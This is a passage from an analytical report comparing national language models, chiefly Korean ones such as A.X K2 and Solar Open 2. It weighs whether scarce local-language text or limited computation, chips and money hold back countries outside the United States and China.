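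KT's tests during training show how much difference well-chosen text can make. Its first model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 29.4% on KMMLU, a set of Korean exam questions on which guessing gives 25%. KT then enlarged it to 11.5 billion parameters by duplicating some of its layers, which barely changed the scores. After training on another 100 billion tokens of carefully selected text, the model scored 47.7% on KMMLU. Its HAERAE score rose from 56.8% to 78.2%, and its score on school mathematics problems rose from 12.9% to 49.2%. KT didn't give the smaller model the same extra training, so the added layers may have helped the larger model learn.

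SK Telecom's much larger A.X K2 still has a weakness in Korean science. On the company's own Korean test, it scored 75.5% on science and mathematics, compared with 83.1% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5. It was slightly ahead on common sense, with 57.5% against 56.4%. A lack of Korean scientific text could explain only part of the science gap, because A.X K2 also trails Qwen3.5 by 3.7 points on graduate-level science questions in English.

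### The second generation

A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active for each token. Upstage's Solar Open 2 has 250 billion, 15 billion of them active. Upstage copied about 2% of Solar Open 2's parameters from the first Solar Open and trained the rest from random values. The table compares both models with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open Chinese model, using scores from SK Telecom's report and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report*. A dash means the developer reported no score.

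| Test | Solar Open 2, 250B | A.X K2, 688B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 284B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean professional exams | 78.4 | 80.5 | 78.8 to 78.9 |
| CLIcK | 90.7 | 91.6 | 89.2 to 89.6 |
| HAERAE | 73.8 | – | 73.1 |
| Korean law | 75.5 | – | 72.8 |
| Korean medical exams | 93.0 | – | 94.1 |
| KoBALT | – | 73.0 | 75.3 |

The two companies are rivals, but their scores for DeepSeek's model differ by at most 0.4 points on the tests they share. That makes the first two rows more believable than most figures from developers.

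The pattern resembles that of the first Solar Open. The Korean models lead by about one to three points on culture and law and trail slightly on linguistics. Upstage reports an average over nine Korean tests of 85.4% for its own model and 84.9% for DeepSeek's. Three of the tests are Upstage's own, and without them the averages are 83.9% and 83.6%.

Users may notice a larger difference than these exams suggest. In Upstage's blind comparison of answers in 835 turns of Korean conversation, judges preferred Solar Open 2's answer in 44.1% of turns and DeepSeek's in 26.6%, and called the rest ties. Solar Open 2 had its biggest leads in honesty, safety and alignment, where a good answer can depend on Korean norms or on how Koreans see a disputed issue. The models were about even in general usefulness.

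SK Telecom and Upstage both improved their Korean scores with less training text than before. SK Telecom used about 10 trillion tokens for A.X K1 and 8.5 trillion for A.X K2, yet the KoBALT score rose from 51.0% to 73.0%. Upstage also used far less text for Solar Open 2, most of it English, but its score rose by 14 points on the professional exams and by 12 on CLIcK.

The newer models are larger, and their developers also chose the training text more carefully and changed the later stages of training, so nobody can say how much each change contributed to the improvement. The exception to that improvement is HAERAE, a test of specific facts about Korea, on which Solar Open 2 scored only half a point higher than Solar Open. Better reasoning may not help much with such questions, or faulty questions may keep every model's score down.

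### The government's competition

Solar Open 2 and A.X K2 are entries in a government competition to develop a Korean model that can rival the leading American and Chinese ones. The project began with five teams, as Lee reports in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI* (2026). The government eliminated Naver Cloud and NC AI in January 2026, then admitted a startup, Motif Technologies, which it eliminated in August. It will choose the final two teams early in 2027, according to 박 in *업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모' 최종 단계 진출…내년 초 2개팀 선정* (2026).

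The science ministry later published the full second-round scores, which 최, 안 and 서 (2026) report in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*.

| Team and model | Benchmarks (of 40) | Experts (of 35) | Users (of 25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom, A.X K2 | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage, Solar Open 2 | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research, K-EXAONE 2.0 | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
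| Motif, Motif 3 | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Of the 40 benchmark points, 25 came from an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. It combines nine tests of office work, coding, science, factual knowledge and long documents, and none specifically tests Korean. Motif 3 scored 47 on the index, Solar Open 2 37, A.X K2 35 and K-EXAONE 2.0 31, as 서 (2026) reports in *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'*. The ministry said Motif's score was the tenth highest in the world and the highest outside the United States and China. Korean's small share of web data evidently didn't keep a Korean startup from building a model with strong general ability.

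Motif lost because experts and users rated it lowest. A vice minister told reporters that it was weaker in usability and practical application. The other 15 benchmark points came from a test by a Korean government agency. Motif earned 12.7 of them, close to SK Telecom's leading 13.4, so its low ratings don't mean that its Korean was poor.

LG's first K-EXAONE had the best benchmark score in the first round, 33.6 of 40, but its successor had the worst in the second. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) gives the first model's size as 236 billion parameters. LG said it had to make the model much larger to compete with the best in the world, and that slower gains at this stage are part of that process (안 and 서, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"*, 2026). LG didn't mention a shortage of Korean text.

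### Japan, India, Southeast Asia and Europe

Much as in the Gulf, developers in other countries have chosen between adapting a foreign model and training a new one from scratch. The examples here date from 2023 to 2025, and the foreign models they competed with are now old.

Researchers in Tokyo made the first Swallow models in 2023 by training Meta's Llama 2 on about 100 billion more tokens, roughly 90% of them Japanese. The 70-billion-parameter version scored about 70% on NIILC, a set of questions based on Japanese Wikipedia, compared with about 53% for the original Llama 2, but it lost a few points on English tests. The gain is consistent with Saito and colleagues' finding, across many Japanese models, that knowledge of Japan depends on Japanese text.

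Sailor2 (2025) took the same approach for 13 Southeast Asian languages. Its developers trained enlarged versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on 400 billion tokens of text in the region's languages and 100 billion tokens of replay. They reported that the 20-billion-parameter version won about half of its comparisons with OpenAI's GPT-4o in those languages. A language model judged the answers and may have missed unnatural phrasing.

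In 2024, the Indian company Sarvam trained Sarvam-1 from scratch, with only 2 billion parameters. It assembled about 2 trillion tokens in ten Indian languages, using synthetic text to make up for the shortage of good web pages. In Sarvam's own tests, the model beat similarly sized versions of Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.2 in those languages.

Switzerland's Apertus (2025) is also built from scratch, with up to 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. About 40% of its training text is in languages other than English, and the text covers more than 1,800 languages. Its developers found that it translated between German and Romansh better than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Romansh has only tens of thousands of speakers, so large foreign companies have little commercial reason to work on it.

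### Where local models win

The table brings these models together. For the adapted models, the token counts leave out what the original model had already read.

| Model | How developers built it | Tokens in its own languages | Total tokens | Result in the local language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open, 102B | From scratch | 1.1 trillion | 19.7 trillion | 1.7 points above GPT OSS on CLIcK |
| Solar Open 2, 250B | Almost from scratch | Under 20% of the main mixture | About 12 trillion | 1.5 points above DeepSeek-V4-Flash on CLIcK |
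| A.X K2, 688B | From scratch | At least 1.1 trillion | 8.2 trillion | 2.0 points above DeepSeek-V4-Flash on CLIcK |
| Swallow, 70B | Adapted from Llama 2 | About 90 billion | About 100 billion | About 17 points above Llama 2 on NIILC |
| Sailor2, 20B | Adapted from Qwen2.5 | 400 billion | 500 billion | About level with GPT-4o in conversation |
| Sarvam-1, 2B | From scratch | About 2 trillion | Not compared | Above Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 at similar sizes |
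| Apertus, 70B | From scratch | About 6 trillion not in English | 15 trillion | Above Llama 3.3 at translating Romansh |

Local models do best on facts about the country, its law and its culture, and in languages that foreign developers have neglected. They tend to lose on science, and their results in mathematics are mixed. Solar Open trailed GPT OSS by ten points in Korean competition mathematics, while A.X K2 beat all seven models it was compared with on an English mathematics competition.

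National models' lead on local knowledge shrinks as models grow. On HAERAE, the Korean model Kanana, with 8 billion parameters, scored almost 14 points higher than the Qwen3 model of the same size. Solar Open, with about 100 billion parameters, led its rival by 2.5 points, and Solar Open 2, with 250 billion, led by 0.7. The larger models were also compared with newer rivals, so size may not be the only cause. The pattern was similar in Arabic, where a general-purpose model with about 30 billion parameters was already ahead of Jais 3 on most cultural tests.

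The advantage doesn't disappear at any single size, but somewhere between 30 and 100 billion parameters it falls to a few points in languages that the big developers take seriously, such as Korean and Arabic. A large model can still be weak in a language. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters but scored 80.9% on CLIcK, almost 11 points below A.X K2.

All of these leads depend on which models the developers chose for comparison. SK Telecom compared A.X K2 only with open models. Upstage left open models with more than 320 billion parameters out of its main comparison, and its only closed models were the small, fast Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini. Haiku scored 38.5% on HAERAE, which is suspiciously low beside its 90.6% on Korean mathematics and makes Solar Open 2's lead over closed models look bigger.

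The choice of test questions also affects rankings. SK Telecom removed 87 of the 503 questions from an English test of long documents because they contained Chinese characters. A.X K2 then moved from third place to second, passing the Chinese model GLM-5.1. The company published both rankings, but few developers report the results they decided not to use.

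## How much do computing power and money explain?

Training the largest American models takes well over a hundred times as much computation as training a typical national model. That gap probably limits national models' general ability more than a shortage of text does, because a developer in Seoul can download the English web as easily as one in California. The gap in computation explains much less about the models' local knowledge.

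### Counting the computation

The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. A model needs about two operations per parameter to process a token in training, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives a simple estimate:

computation = 6 × parameters × training tokens

The table applies the formula to five models, using only the active parameters for mixture-of-experts models. The token counts for Solar Open and K2 Horizon include a second stage of training after the main pretraining run. The K2 Horizon figures come from *K2-Horizon* (2026).

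| Model | Country | Sum | Computation (10²⁴ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open | South Korea | 6 × 12 billion × 20.85 trillion | 1.5 |
| A.X K2 | South Korea | 6 × 33 billion × 8.5 trillion | 1.7 |
| K2 Horizon, 375B | United Arab Emirates | 6 × 23.6 billion × 17.0 trillion | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion | 3.3 |
| Apertus, 70B | Switzerland | 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion | 6.3 |

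Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 500 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is roughly 330 times the figure for Solar Open, 210 times the figure for K2 Horizon and 150 times the figure for DeepSeek-V3. The Grok estimate probably includes reinforcement learning, which the table's figures leave out, so the true ratios may be somewhat smaller. Computation for frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, so a 330-fold gap equals about three and a half years of growth.

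Newer American models may be larger still. A rough estimate in the LessWrong forum post *My picture of the present in AI* is about 1,000 × 10²⁴ FLOP each for Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model known as Spud. It assumes 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for three months at 40% of their top speed. Neither company publishes the figure, so this is an outsider's guess.

The formula also leaves out training that developers discard. While pretraining the largest K2 Horizon model, the team went back to an earlier saved version 40 times, mostly after the loss suddenly jumped. The longest of these rollbacks discarded about 141 billion tokens of training, more than all the Czech text in HPLT 3.0.

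### Comparing the two shortages

The corrected scaling law from the first section allows a shortage of computation and a shortage of text to be compared by their effect on loss. If computation is divided optimally between model size and text, the law predicts a loss of 1.950 for Solar Open's computing budget and 1.864 for Grok 4's, a difference of 0.086. For a model of fixed size, cutting the text from 20 trillion tokens to about 450 billion raises the loss by the same amount.

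A developer who trained only on the French in HPLT 3.0 would therefore lose slightly less from limited text (0.075) than Upstage loses from limited computation. With only Czech, the loss from limited text would be nearly twice Upstage's loss from limited computation, and with only Basque it would be about eight times Upstage's loss.

But hardly anyone needs to train on Czech alone. Adding English text makes up for much of the missing Czech, at least in mathematics and science, but it doesn't reduce the shortage of computing power. The comparison is rough, because the law comes from older models that use all their parameters for every token.

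### Chips

Upstage had 480 of Nvidia's B200 chips and three months for pretraining. The *Solar Open Technical Report* gives these limits as the reason for choosing a model with about 100 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active. Pretraining would have taken about 119 days at the initial speed of 4,000 tokens per second per chip, longer than the three months available. Upstage's engineers raised the speed to 7,200 tokens per second, which cuts the time to 66 days if the chips run without stopping. Grok 4's training would take the same chips more than 60 years at that speed.

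The Fanar team in Qatar had 256 H100 chips for its entire second-generation platform, including speech, images and translation. Google trained Gemma 3 27B, Fanar's starting model, on 14 trillion tokens, which took about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 40% of their top speed, Fanar's chips would need more than eight months to repeat that run, even if they did nothing else. The team reports training Gemma on roughly 120 billion more tokens, which took only about 1% as much computation, so Fanar benefited from Google's computing power as well as its training text.

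The leading American developers have far more computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 they each used the equivalent of between 615,000 H100s (Grok's developer) and 1.74 million (OpenAI). The smallest of these fleets is 2,400 times the size of Fanar's. Much of this computing power serves customers, though. OpenAI used only about half of its computing power for research and training in 2025.

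### Money and staff

Solar Open's 66 days on 480 chips come to about 760,000 chip-hours, or about $4 million at an assumed rent of $5 per chip-hour. Training Grok 4 cost around $500 million, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

The final training run is only a small part of the expense. OpenAI spent about $9 billion on computation for research and training in 2025, much of it for experiments, according to the same article. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

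Governments will find it hard to match private investment in AI. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, fourteen times what the US government spent on AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026) reports that more than 60 countries have published an AI strategy, but only a handful have funded their own computing power to support it.

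A country with money can rent chips, unless export controls prevent it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-equipped American developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

Chips and money don't guarantee a good model either. GPT-5 probably took less computation to train than OpenAI's earlier GPT-4.5, but it is clearly better because OpenAI had learned to get more out of the later stages of training. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* makes a similar point about Grok 4, which wasn't markedly better than smaller rivals despite its huge training run. Some observers think this is because Grok 4 lacked the improved methods that other companies had found.

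Better design can also save a great deal of computation. The K2 Horizon family includes a model that uses all 32 billion of its parameters for each token and a mixture-of-experts model that uses about a seventh as many. The team trained both on the same 22 trillion tokens. At the end of pretraining, the mixture-of-experts model scored only 1.2 to 3.7 points lower on four common tests.

Such skill depends partly on computing power, because researchers learn what works by running experiments. Having many researchers isn't enough. Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers and developers per person, according to Stanford HAI, but neither has built a frontier model. Switzerland's Apertus took almost twice as much computation to train as DeepSeek-V3 but is much weaker in general ability. Its developers left out text from websites that had opted out of AI training and chose a design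 that uses every parameter for every token.

### Britain, Canada and Australia

If text were the main limit, the other English-speaking countries should have some of the best national models, because about half of the world's websites are in English, by W3Techs' count.

English-speaking countries other than the United States don't stand out in AI development. In a June 2026 talk, published as Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, George Cameron of the testing company Artificial Analysis showed that most developers of leading models are based in the United States and China. The others he named are in France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Cameron said that Australia has no competitive model and that he doesn't expect one soon. Two months later, South Korea's Motif 3 had the highest score outside the United States and China on his company's index, above every model from Britain,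 Canada or Australia, even though only 0.9% of websites are in Korean.

Britain is a harder case than Australia because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists DeepMind's models under both Britain and the United States. It scores models on an index that combines many benchmarks, and DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro ranks first in its data to December 2025, with 154. If Gemini counts as British, Britain is at the frontier, but with an American owner's money and chips. The best model from a purely British company is Stability AI's Stable Beluga 2, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 2, with 117. Britain evidently has the text and the researchers, so it is more likely to be short of capital and chips.

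Canada has Cohere, a Toronto company that sells its own models to businesses. No Canadian or Australian model appears among the higher scores in Epoch AI's data, but no Korean model does either, so the absence is weak evidence about the quality of Canadian and Australian models.

The comparison has a serious weakness. People in Britain and Australia can already use the best American models in their own language, so their governments have less reason to pay for a national one, whereas South Korea's government set up a competition and chose the winners. The English-speaking countries do show that plentiful text isn't enough to produce a strong national model. But none of them has scarce text, so the comparison can't rule out that scarcity does harm.

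### Mistral and Falcon

France's Mistral AI has come closer to the frontier. Its Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, scored 135 on Epoch AI's index, level with OpenAI's o1-preview from eight months earlier. OpenAI's best model at the time, o3, scored 147, and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 139. These scores are uncertain by several points. Leading models have since improved, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 166 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

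People often cite Mistral as proof that a company outside the English-speaking world can succeed by training mostly on English. Mistral probably did succeed this way, but it doesn't publish how much of its training text is in each language.

The evidence for Falcon is better. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trained its early Falcon models mostly on RefinedWeb, a large collection of English web pages it had cleaned itself. The biggest, Falcon-180B, had 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens in 2023. That comes to 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than was used to train DeepSeek-V3.

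Falcon-180B nevertheless scored only 111 on Epoch AI's index. Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 114 with less than a quarter of the computation, although the margins of error overlap. A version of DeepSeek-V3, released 18 months after Falcon-180B, scored 137. Falcon's developers had English text and a large budget by the standards of the time, so a lack of either doesn't explain the result. DeepSeek trained a model with far fewer active parameters on four times as much text, and had better methods for the later stages of training.

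The Emirates' newer K2 Horizon took less computation than Falcon-180B. In the K2 team's tests, the largest K2 Horizon model was compared with four open models released around the same time and came first or second on most coding and agent tasks. It was weaker in expert-level science.

### What developers say they lack

Chinese developers mostly name chips as their main constraint. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that money had never been a problem for the company, but the ban on shipping advanced chips was. In its December 2025 report on DeepSeek-V3.2, the company acknowledged that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models. It attributed the gap to using less computation in training and planned to fix it with more pretraining. This explanation is striking because a shortage of text should show most clearly as a gap in knowledge.

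Money may be a bigger problem for other Chinese companies. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, according to Epoch AI.

In Qatar, Abbas and colleagues name limited computing power and the scarcity of good Arabic text as equally fundamental constraints. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* reports that the GPT-4.5 team at OpenAI, one of the largest users of AI chips, said computing power no longer limited the best models it could produce and good data had become the bottleneck.

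A developer with few chips can't train on all the available text, but one with many chips runs out of good text even in English. Under the corrected scaling law, making the best use of Grok 4's training computation would take about 36 trillion tokens, more than twice the number of English tokens in HPLT 3.0.

No study seems to have weighed data against computation across countries. Saito and colleagues come closest. They compared Japanese and foreign models and found that general ability closely followed the computation spent on English text. But they calculated computation by multiplying parameters by tokens, so a model trained on more text counted as having used more computation. The formula at the start of this section has the same problem. Separating the effects of data and computation would require training models with equal computation on different amounts of a language's text, at several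 computing budgets. The experiments on repeated text do this for small models, but no country has done it with large ones.

### Why text still matters

Computing budgets depend partly on language. A company that builds a model for English speakers can sell it around the world, while one that builds a model for Basque speakers has fewer than a million potential customers. Investors therefore put more money into models for widely spoken languages with wealthy speakers, which also tend to have the most web text. Part of the apparent effect of money therefore comes from the language's market. Web share doesn't explain that part, because doubling the number of Basque web pages wouldn't double the number of Basque customers.

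Developers also spend money on text, paying publishers for books, specialists for worked solutions, and native speakers for checking. The K2 team used computing power to produce text directly, having models write about 10 trillion tokens of its pretraining data. A country that can't afford chips often can't afford these substitutes for web text either, so its shortage of text is partly due to a lack of money.

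A little computation on the right text can improve a model's ability in the local language more than a lot of computation on other text. *Jais 3* describes adapting the K2 Horizon models to Arabic. For most of these models, the main Arabic stage took only about 1% of the computation already spent on them, yet it contributed to their large gains in Arabic.

Extra computation helps a model remember facts in its training text, but it can't supply facts that the text leaves out. Better recall may be why DeepSeek expects extra computation to widen its model's knowledge.
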